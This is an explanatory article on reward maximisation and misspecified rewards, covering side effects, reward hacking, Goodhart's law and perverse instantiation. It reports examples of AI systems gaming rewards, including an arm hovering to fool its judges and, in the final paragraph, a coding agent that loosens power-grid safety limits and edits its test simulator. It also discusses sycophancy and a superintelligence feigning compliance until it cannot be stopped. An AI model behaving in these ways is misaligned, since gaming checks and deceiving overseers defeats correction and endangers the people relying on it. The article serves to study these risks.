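# Reward maximisation by a superintelligent AI and the risk of harmful side effects

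## What does it mean for an AI to maximise a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program learns how to act from a numerical score called the reward. The designers decide what earns reward, and the program finds by trial and error which actions earn the most. The method has produced programs that beat people at chess and Go, and AI companies use it to train language models. As a group of researchers explained in The Conversation, the hope is that if a program gets reward only for doing what people want, the actions that maximise its reward will be the ones people want.

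A program that makes a number as large as it can has no reason to protect anything the number leaves out. This hardly matters for a program that plays Go, but some researchers think a machine far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe this way, even if neither the machine nor anyone who built it meant harm. Others think the argument relies on assumptions that real systems do not satisfy.

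### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning distinguishes between an agent, which makes the decisions, and its environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves from one state to another, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. For a robot in an office, the state might consist of the robot's position, its battery level and what is on the floor, and the actions might be moves in four directions. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state.

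A reward function can be very short. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of backgammon, where the reward is zero for every move until the game ends, then a number between −192 and +192 that depends on the result and the stakes. That is enough to define the task. The difficulty is in working out which moves lead to a good ending, since a strong mid-game position earns no reward in itself.

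So the agent has to look past the next reward to the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Designers often discount later rewards, that is, count them for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next one, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works out the case of an agent that earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. With γ = 0.99 that reward is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so there is a slight advantage in hurrying. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. One can also read γ as the chance that the interaction goes on for another step. On that reading, a factor of 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second gives the agent a horizon of about two seconds.

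The same policy can bring different returns on different runs, because the environment is partly a matter of chance. The expected return is the average over those runs, with each possible return weighted by its probability. A reward maximiser is an agent that picks whichever policy has the highest expected return:

π* = arg max E[G | π]

Here π stands for a policy, E for the expected value, and π* for the policy that makes it largest. A computer can calculate this ideal policy if the designers know exactly how the environment works and the environment has few enough states. Usually the designers don't know this, so, as Murphy explains, they use learning methods that search for a good policy.

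### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The paper gives no figures, but suppose the robot earns 10 for delivering the box and loses 1 for every step. The short route takes 4 steps and knocks over the vase, while the route around the vase takes 6. Without discounting, the short route has a return of 10 − 4 = 6 and the long route a return of 10 − 6 = 4, so a reward maximiser takes the short route and breaks the vase.

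The robot has not malfunctioned. It may have an excellent camera and accurately predict that driving into the vase will break it, but the vase doesn't affect its decision because no term in the reward depends on it.

Discounting does not make the robot avoid the vase either. At γ = 0.99 the short route has a return of 5.76 and the long route 3.66, and the short route stays better for every γ above zero. A random obstacle might protect the vase. Suppose a door on the short route is sometimes shut, and the robot then has to double back, taking 12 steps in all for a return of −2. If this happens one time in ten, the short route has an expected return of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.2, and the robot still takes it. If it happens more than one time in four, the long route has the higher expected return, and the robot avoids the vase only because the door is shut so often.

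In this literature, a side effect is a change the AI makes to the world that its reward function neither rewards nor penalises. Side effects can be harmless, or even welcome. Amodei and colleagues expect them to be bad on average, because the present state of a room tends to reflect what people want from it, and disrupting it is more likely to make it worse than better. They also point out that an agent with such a reward function might cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. In the example the gain is two steps, but a hundredth of a step would have been enough to lead to the same disruption.

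The obvious repair is to put the vase into the reward. Suppose the owner rates a broken vase as a loss of 5.

| Route | Steps | Vase | Return under the original reward | Return if a broken vase costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | broken | 6 | 1 |
| Long | 6 | intact | 4 | 4 |

With the extra term, the robot goes round the vase. The right-hand column shows the true reward, which is what the designers want, written as a reward function. The column beside it shows the proxy reward, the imperfect version they gave the robot. Any penalty above 2 would have changed the robot's route, so the designers didn't need a precise number here. The difficulty is that somebody has to think beforehand of the vase, the walls, the electrical sockets and whatever else is in the room. Some researchers would therefore rather penalise change in general than list the objects to protect.

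The idea of a true reward assumes that one exists. Many people in the field accept the reward hypothesis, put forward by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these requirements exclude goals that a person cannot rank against each other or that share no common measure, so a reward function cannot represent them. If an owner has no answer to how many minutes' delay a family heirloom is worth, the designers have no true reward to copy in that respect. This makes their job harder in general, but it doesn't justify the robot's reward, because the owner of the vase knows which route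 is better.

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not want. It can leave the job undone, whereas in the vase example the box still arrives. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no messes. It could earn that reward by cleaning the office, but also by covering the mess with something it can't see through or by disabling its own vision.

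### The reward in training and the goal afterwards

So far we have described the robot as using the reward function itself to compare the returns of different routes. Some systems do work roughly like that. They predict where each plan would lead, add up the rewards and choose the plan with the highest total. But a designer can also use the reward only during training, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe in *Artificial Intelligence*. The system attempts a task and receives a reward signal for how well it did. The training process then modifies the system so that it will do better next time. After enough rounds, the designers can stop computing the reward and keep the policy it has shaped. That policy need not aim at the reward, or at anything at all.

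The three philosophers illustrate this with a 2022 experiment by Shah and others, who trained an AI to collect virtual apples while avoiding attacks from monsters. The AI learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. When the experimenters placed it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although this was now a waste of effort. The reward was not at fault; the AI had learned a habit that was associated with high reward in training but not elsewhere. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

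If the finished system pursues the reward, its safety depends on what the reward contains, and improving the reward is the right way to make it safer. If it pursues some other goal it learned during training, even a perfect reward would not guarantee good behaviour, and a flawed reward would not necessarily cause the disaster that the flaw suggests. Experiments are needed to determine which description fits today's trained models.

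### Where the worry comes from

The mathematician Wiener (1960) raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, before any machine was capable enough to justify it, though checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also warned that a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted. He concluded that when a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, and not just something that resembles it. The condition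 about speed deserves as much attention as the famous phrase, because a factory owner who checks the stock every week can stop production while the surplus is still small.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a case in which the owner has no chance to notice the problem. It concerns a superintelligence, an AI that is more capable than people in virtually every domain, including scientific creativity and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. In his example, a well-meaning team of programmers builds such a machine by mistake, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Taking over the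 Earth is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The delivery robot has instrumental goals too. Its reward does not include battery charge, but it has to keep its battery charged to deliver boxes.

The paperclip story is a thought experiment and gives no evidence about what designers will build. It also assumes that a superintelligence would be a maximiser, an assumption that Burden et al. (2023) single out in their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Humans are the most generally intelligent species known, and they do not obviously choose what to do by maximising a utility function.

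In 2016 Amodei and colleagues brought the subject into machine learning, largely by leaving superintelligence out. They thought that extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussion, so they wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour, in the kinds of systems engineers were already building. Side effects and reward hacking were the two accidents on their list that came from a wrong objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned side effects into a small computer game based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The reward depends only on reaching the goal, and experimenters can see whether the agent does something irreversible on the way. This made the problem testable but moved it further from Bostrom's question, because an agent on a small grid has no means of doing anything drastic.

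### The argument in four claims

To get from a broken vase to a catastrophe, the argument needs four claims.

1. The reward is flawed. The designers give the AI a proxy that omits or mismeasures something people care about.
2. The AI is very capable. It can find plans that people would not foresee, and carry them out against opposition. As Bales and colleagues stress, this requires neither consciousness nor humanlike desires, only great skill at the tasks that are useful for gaining power.
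3. The AI pursues the reward. It really does choose its actions for their expected return, including in situations unlike those it met in training.
4. The harm is catastrophic. The policy that scores best under the flawed reward leads to globally devastating harm, or threatens human existence or autonomy, where a milder flaw would cost a vase or a bottling company.

Any one of these claims can be false while others are true. Wiener's factory faithfully pursues a flawed objective, and the result is a bankruptcy. The shield-collecting agent did not pursue its reward in the relevant sense. Because the argument needs all four claims, modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones above it are true, should give the conclusion about a 24% chance. The remaining 76% is not the chance that AI is safe, because a capable system that doesn't pursue its reward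 could still have a bad goal left over from training and do as much damage as one that pursues a bad reward.

Bales and colleagues separately consider why anyone would switch such a machine on, and they offer several answers. Some people may not take the danger seriously. Competing companies and governments may move too fast to pay it enough attention. A system might also appear safe during development and become dangerous only once people use it.

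## What goes wrong with rewards that sound harmless?

A designer could easily forget the vase, since it has nothing to do with delivering boxes. A reward for human happiness, or for a cure for cancer, looks safer because people want those things. A designer can check such a reward by asking which policy would score highest under it, including policies that no decent person would consider. This means assuming an agent that is extremely capable and pursues only the reward. The assumption may be false of real systems, but it separates the flaws of the reward from the limitations of the agent.

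### Happiness and smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed human happiness as the reward for machines far more intelligent than people. He distrusted laws of conduct for robots because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes. Instead, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more capable machines as their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The more capable machines would also learn to predict future happiness and act on their predictions.

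Hibbard himself saw that a machine that maximises average happiness might gain by causing the deaths of unhappy people. If four people score 9, 8, 7 and 2, the average is 6.5, and it rises to 8 when the person at 2 dies. Maximising the total removes this incentive only if the unhappy person's score is positive, as it is here, where the death lowers the total from 26 to 24. But Hibbard's scheme counts unhappiness as negative, so that person might score −2 instead. The total is then 22, and the death raises it to 24. Hibbard wanted the machine to resemble a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed, but he did not turn this into a formula.

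Five years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, raised a different worry in a draft book chapter. He asked whether a machine with Hibbard's reward, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) dismissed this as absurd because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny picture from a human face. He added in a June 2006 mailing-list message that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build systems that recognise faces and voices more accurately than people do.

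Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two things apart is different from knowing which of them should count as a smile. The machine learns what counts from labelled examples, and more than one rule can fit the same examples:

| Example | In the training data? | Rule A: smiles on people | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person smiling | Yes | Counts | Counts |
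| Frown, cat, boat or car | Yes | Does not count | Does not count |
| Molecule-sized smiling face | No | Does not count | Counts |

An enormous number of rules fit the labelled examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images and 2^N ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. After n labelled examples, 2^(N − n) of those rules still fit all the data. A learning program can classify new images only because its design favours some rules over others, and the people who labelled the pictures may favour different ones.

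This proves that the examples alone cannot settle the question, but not that a learning program would choose the wrong rule. Hibbard could reasonably say that a good program wouldn't. Engineers could also add Yudkowsky's tiny faces to the training data and label them as wrong. Strange cases that nobody has thought of are a harder problem, because a maximiser searches for whatever scores well, however odd.

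Even a perfect recogniser would not be enough, because a smile is only evidence of happiness. Yudkowsky pointed out that a weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work properly. A much stronger one could force people's faces into a permanent smile. *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's book, goes through the possible patches, and an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies summarises them. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles in a beaming expression. If the programmers forbid it to act directly on those muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they then ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each patch rules out the plan it was written to prevent and leaves the AI with the next-best one, so it helps only if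 that next plan is acceptable.

Bostrom calls this pattern perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set it. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, objects that "intentions" is too vague. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, it made a move in the second game that it estimated a human player had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Its designers had not intended that move either, and people use AI partly because it finds solutions they haven't thought of. The definition works better if it refers to what the designers would think of the plan once they understood it. AlphaGo's designers had good reason to welcome the move, while Bostrom's programmers would be horrified by the paralysis. The revised definition is only useful to programmers if they find out about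 the plan while they can still stop it.

### Approval

If designers cannot define happiness, they could let people judge for themselves and base the reward on a button or a rating. By 2004, Hibbard had moved partway towards this with a revised design in which the machine keeps learning what human happiness looks like, and agreement from the people it currently recognises reinforces that learning. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then mass-produce whatever it counts as programmers saying yes.

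Under an approval reward, the best policy is whatever gets the most approval for the least effort. Good work is one way to get it, but an agent can also flatter or pressure the person, or hide its mistakes. (It might also take over the button, which needs separate treatment.) Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, describe an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball while people judged its attempts through a camera. It learned to hover its arm between the camera and the ball, which made it look as though it had succeeded.

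Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt to grasp the ball succeeds 6 times in 10, while hovering fools the judges 9 times in 10. If each approval earns a reward of 1, the expected return is 0.9 for hovering and 0.6 for grasping, so the agent learns to hover. A second camera might expose most of the fakes, so that hovering works only 3 times in 10 and the agent does better by learning to grasp. This patch fails if the agent finds a trick that fools the judges more than 6 times in 10 even with both cameras.

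Closer monitoring of an AI doesn't help when the person rating its work is mistaken about what they are rating. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2022 finding by Perez and others that language models trained on human ratings tend to be sycophantic, giving different answers depending on the user's likely views. A person who holds a false belief may sincerely prefer the answer that confirms it. People may also approve of something before its harms appear, as with a medicine whose side effects take years to develop. Still, companies have used human ratings to make useful language models. An exploitable reward doesn't necessarily produce a bad policy if honest work is the easiest way to earn it.

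### Curing cancer as fast as possible

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives an example in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the AI has read all the biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours so that it can test the compounds on everyone, which is the fastest way to find a cure. Thorstad (2026) quotes the passage in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

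A death every 3.5 seconds comes to about 9 million a year, so there is good reason to hurry. But the reward is faulty because it depends only on speed. Suppose the AI loses one point for each day until it finds a cure. A careful research programme that takes ten years has a return of about −3,650, while the plan Russell describes has a return of −100 if it takes 100 days. The tumours are a side effect, like the broken vase, because the reward doesn't depend on them.

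The designers could subtract points for cancer deaths instead of for days. Any deaths from the artificial tumours would then count against the plan, but the AI could reduce cancer deaths by having people die of something else first. Wolf-Brenner mentions a similar case, in which an AI reduces deaths in childbirth by sterilising every man. If the designers count deaths from all causes, the AI can still run agonising experiments that people survive. They could require consent, but then they would have to define it well enough to exclude signatures that a very persuasive machine obtains by deception.

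These amendments improve the reward, but the designers may never be able to finish making them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to writing laws without loopholes when people put substantial effort into satisfying the letter of a law and not its spirit. Russell similarly compares rules that restrict what an AI may do to tax law. But governments still collect taxes under imperfect laws, because courts interpret the unclear passages and legislators close loopholes after people have exploited them. So the comparison supports serious alarm only if the AI can do irreversible harm before anyone has time to correct the rules.

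### A boat that went in circles

The best-known real case of a reward that went wrong involved CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described an agent that had learned to play it. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race and used it as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

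DeepMind (2020) classified the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward for steps on the way to the real goal. Designers use these to guide an agent that would otherwise, as in backgammon, earn reward only at the end. Shaping can be safe if it has the right mathematical form, which researchers call potential-based. Each state of the game gets a number Φ (phi), for instance one that rises as the boat approaches the finish. For every move from state s to state s′, the agent receives

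γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting (γ = 1), a boat that goes from A to B to C and back to A earns [Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0, so the shaping adds no incentive to circle instead of finishing. But this repair requires the designers to write down the real goal, which they can do for a race but nobody has done for human happiness.

OpenAI considered other fixes. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom try to finish the race, or people could rate its attempts. A very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. The agent could also learn a kind of common sense from many other racing games, though OpenAI warned that this might go wrong too. If those games give only a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent may wrongly treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where the stakes are higher.

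OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing", and most cases of this type are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe another, in which researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it turned the red brick over. The agent could affect very little, its strange behaviour was obvious, and the researchers could change the reward and train again. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's book, contrasts ordinary failures like these with what he calls malignant failures, which involve human extinction and allow no second try. A malignant failure also requires a very capable agent, so its designers must already have succeeded at most of what they were attempting. The boat is good evidence that competent people write flawed rewards, even for a simple game, but very little evidence about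 whether they would fail to notice and correct a flaw in a system that mattered more.

### Would a superintelligence understand what people meant?

The most serious objection to the stories above is that a superintelligence would know what races are for, whereas the boat-racing agent had no concept of a race beyond what its training gave it. A superintelligence would also know that people who ask for a cure for cancer do not want tumours. Hibbard made a version of this objection in 2006.

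Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, applies the objection to another of Russell's examples, in which a climate-control system restores the old level of carbon dioxide by reducing the human population to zero. She finds it odd that the imagined machine surpasses people in general wisdom and social skills but lacks their common sense. In her view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that cannot easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. She expects that a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives and its other abilities together, as part of human society, and that common sense, values and social judgement would temper how it pursued those objectives. She acknowledges that she cannot prove this. In a later Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she argues that nothing in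 current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a superintelligence that has no goals of its own until people insert them.

In a passage that IEET quotes, Bostrom acknowledged that "the AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But he argued that its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it would care about their meaning only as a means to that goal. It might, for example, find out what they meant so that it could pretend to comply until nobody could stop it.

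Better understanding makes a reward maximiser's predictions more accurate, but it does not change its reward function. A more intelligent delivery robot could predict that the owner would be upset if it broke the vase, and it would still take the short route. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they still use contraception.

This seems right as an answer to Hibbard, because an agent can recognise a mistake in its reward and have no motive to correct it. Mitchell goes further than Hibbard and doubts that anyone could build a generally intelligent agent with a fixed, arbitrary reward. "Social judgement" here could mean predicting how people will react, which a confidence trickster does well and uses to exploit them. It could also mean caring about how they react, but nobody has shown that general intelligence requires this. Russell criticises a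 related argument, that more intelligent machines will have better goals because more intelligent people do. He says that there is little evidence for the premise and that the conclusion would not follow anyway. Bostrom's reply is also incomplete, because it describes what a maximiser with a badly written goal would do but gives no reason to expect that engineers will build one.

In 2022 Mitchell regarded humanlike concepts as the most important open problem in AI, and thought that machines would need them before anyone could teach them ethics. A year later, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini based an argument for safety on how well language models already handled such concepts. They consider language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to form plans and choose actions. The agent's goals and beliefs are ordinary sentences in a file that people can read. Its designers need not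 translate "cure cancer" into a formula, because the language model can interpret the words much as a person would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of an about 10% chance that people will catastrophically lose control of artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it. They argue that language agents should reduce that chance roughly tenfold, though they rely partly on other advantages, such as people's ability to read the agent's plans.

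Thorstad builds on their point with a small test. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving all living humans tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm. Thorstad concludes that one cannot simply assume that a superintelligence would need to be given its goals in the primitive form that Russell's story requires.

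The test is evidence of how the model interpreted the request. Even with "sole aim" in the question, the model treated speed as one consideration among several, which a program that literally maximised speed would not do. The test is weaker evidence of what an AI would do with real power, because the model was describing imaginary behaviour in a conversation, and Thorstad suggested the terrible plan himself, which made it easy to recognise and reject. A system that controlled actual laboratories and had been trained with rewards for speed would match Russell's example more closely.

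The objection is right that instructing a language model in plain words differs from hard-coding a reward. In Bostrom's examples, programmers have to express happiness in code, and what the machine later learns about happiness doesn't change its goal. A language model learns much about what people mean by happiness before anyone gives it a task, and it uses this knowledge to interpret the task. That makes the crudest cases of perverse instantiation, such as the tumours and the frozen smiles, much less plausible for an agent that really tries to follow the instruction as people intend it.

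An AI that understands what people want may still not try to do it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention InstructGPT, an earlier language model that was trained to answer harmless questions helpfully, but that also understood a question about how to steal without getting caught and answered it. Developers also still use numerical rewards in training. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models got their broadly human goals from imitating human text, and do not behave like maximisers. Reasoning models, however, go through a further stage of training that rewards them for correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as those in mathematics. This resembles the way programs learn to master board games, and it could move the models away from humanlike goals. Such a model may understand perfectly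 when a user asks it to repair a program. But if its developers rewarded it in training whenever a program passed a set of tests, they chose a proxy reward, and the user cannot correct that by wording the request carefully.

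## Does greater ability turn a small error in the reward into a catastrophe?

A reward for passing tests works as long as writing a correct program is the easiest way to pass them. Similarly, school test scores are a good guide to what pupils know until teachers begin to teach to the test. Bengio and colleagues use the school example to illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They also tell an apocryphal story about a factory whose quota was a number of nails, so it produced vast quantities of tiny, useless ones. The planners changed the quota to a weight, and the factory produced huge nails that were just as useless.

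In cases like these, the proxy reward and the true reward rise together at first, but past some point the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. A more capable agent gets further past that point, so Bengio and colleagues conclude that greater ability makes an error in the reward more dangerous. Experiments give this some support. According to a summary in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in 2022 that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

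Goodhart's law gives the direction of the change but not its size. A factory that makes useless nails wastes a lot of steel, but that isn't a catastrophe. Showing that a small error can lead to one requires a model precise enough to prove how far the true reward can fall and under what conditions.

### When the reward leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of attributes that people care about, each scored so that higher is better. The true reward, which they call utility, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The proxy reward rises with some attributes and does not depend on the rest. The agent changes the world step by step, through any physically possible states, until the proxy reward is as high as it can be.

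Suppose an AI divides 10 units of water, giving *a* units to farms and *b* to homes. The true reward is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra unit does less good than the last. The designers measured only the farms' supply, so the proxy reward is *a*. At the start, the farms get 1 unit and the homes get 9.

| Farms (a) = proxy reward | Homes (b) | True reward (ln a + ln b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
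| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

An AI that could move only four units would stop at the best possible division, and the designers might conclude that they had chosen a good reward. With the same reward, an AI that can move 8.9 units leaves people much worse off than if nobody had built it. When the farms have 9 units and the homes have 1, a little more water would do nine times as much good in the homes as on the farms, but the AI still sends it to the farms because the homes do not affect its reward.

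Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about this pattern. The first is that if the agent's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could take a little more from it and raise the proxy reward further. This would be harmless if, for example, the true reward were a + b, which would stay at 10 however the AI divided the water.

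The second theorem gives the conditions for harm. It concerns the set of feasible states whose true reward is at least u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which means, roughly, that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true reward down to u or below, no matter how low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Conversely, without compactness, this guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy. The sum a + b does not meet the compactness condition, because even the most lopsided division does not lower the sum. Diminishing returns, as in the water example, are enough to meet it, given some technical assumptions.

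The theorem requires that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the water example, the true reward reaches zero only if the homes' supply can fall to about 0.1. If the pipes always deliver at least 4 units to the homes, the AI stops at 6 and 4, where the true reward is 3.18, close to the maximum even though the proxy ignores the homes. Laws, physical limits and other people's efforts can also keep an attribute from falling very far. A superintelligence might be able to remove such obstacles, but the theorem does not show that it could.

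The paper's example is a content recommendation system, and the result is milder than the theorem might suggest. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. With every attribute at 5, the true reward is 20. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 for each of those two and nothing for the others, a total of 14.1. The loss is therefore limited to about 30 percent of the true reward, though that is enough to make the product bad and perhaps harmful.

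### When the reward includes everything but weighs it wrongly

A designer could respond by listing every attribute. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report that Neth suggested in 2026 that researchers study proxies that include every attribute in a simplified form. They prove that such proxies can also fail. In their example, a restaurant AI gets reward for both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. For some ways of weighing the two, it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

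Even a very small error in the weights can cause a catastrophe. Suppose the designers of the water system use a + 0.99b as the reward, so that a unit for the homes counts for 99 percent as much as a unit for the farms. Since a unit for the farms always counts for slightly more, a maximiser gives them all 10 units, and the true reward falls without limit. If the designers use 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b instead, the weights are further from equal, but the maximiser gives the farms 6 units and the homes 4, which does almost no harm. The first reward is a good approximation near an even split, where a unit is worth about the same in either place, but a bad one at the extremes, and maximising it leads to an extreme.

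Thorstad suggests that the relevant kind of misalignment is "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent gives far too little weight to how bad it is to disempower people. An agent could misjudge many other trade-offs without being dangerous in this way, so it is not enough to know that a reward contains an error, or even how large the error looks.

Designers can also go wrong by rewarding a means as though it were an end. Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she likes the taste, or for her health even though she dislikes it. An assistant that rewards itself for the vegetables has misunderstood her in the second case. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a small example where this mistake leads to the worst possible result. An agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, passes through an unpleasant state with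 a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward, and then returns to the ordinary state. It can also choose to stay in the unpleasant state.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 and leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the designers mistakenly give the unpleasant state a reward of 1 instead of −1, a full round earns 21 under the proxy, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the unpleasant state earns 1 per step. A maximiser therefore stays there for ever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average. The mistake was only 2 points in a single state, compared with 20 for the goal, but it mattered so much because the agent could collect the small reward at every step and the large one only rarely. The same mistake could have been harmless in a world where the goal was easy to revisit.

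Testing a reward before using it may not reveal errors of this type. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. The AI's values match people's in the other three settings, but it gives the collision the highest value. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and an AI that is wrong about one of them would pass a test that tolerates errors in 0.1 percent of cases. Cross and colleagues prove that in a world with continuously varying states, for any error tolerance above zero, some catastrophic proxy passes the test.

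The proof shows that a catastrophic proxy exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call their proxy "not particularly natural", since it matches people's preferences almost everywhere and has a sharp spike at the worst possible state. The junction's designers would also probably test for collisions first rather than pick settings at random, though testing protects them only against the disasters they can think of.

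The danger also depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants by a test score, and a misprint adds a million points to one score in 10,000. An employer who chooses from ten applicants will probably never see a misprint, but one who chooses from 100,000 will see about ten and hire one of those people, who is on average no better than anyone else. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extremely good options, and on which options the errors favour. If misprints happened mostly to the worst applicants, a wider search would lead to worse hires. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case of this kind, in which the true reward tends towards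 zero as optimisation increases.

### How much would the designers have to tell the AI?

Proving that bad proxies exist does not show how hard they are to avoid. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy addressed this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) by asking how much information about people's wishes a reward must contain before it is safe to maximise.

Their result is about consequentialist rewards, which depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieves it. A reward for curing cancer is consequentialist, while a reward for doing what a human doctor would do at each step is not. Consequentialist rewards are attractive because designers can use them to ask for something they do not know how to do themselves.

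The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. An outcome is the entire record of what follows, including requests, sensor data and test logs. The proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

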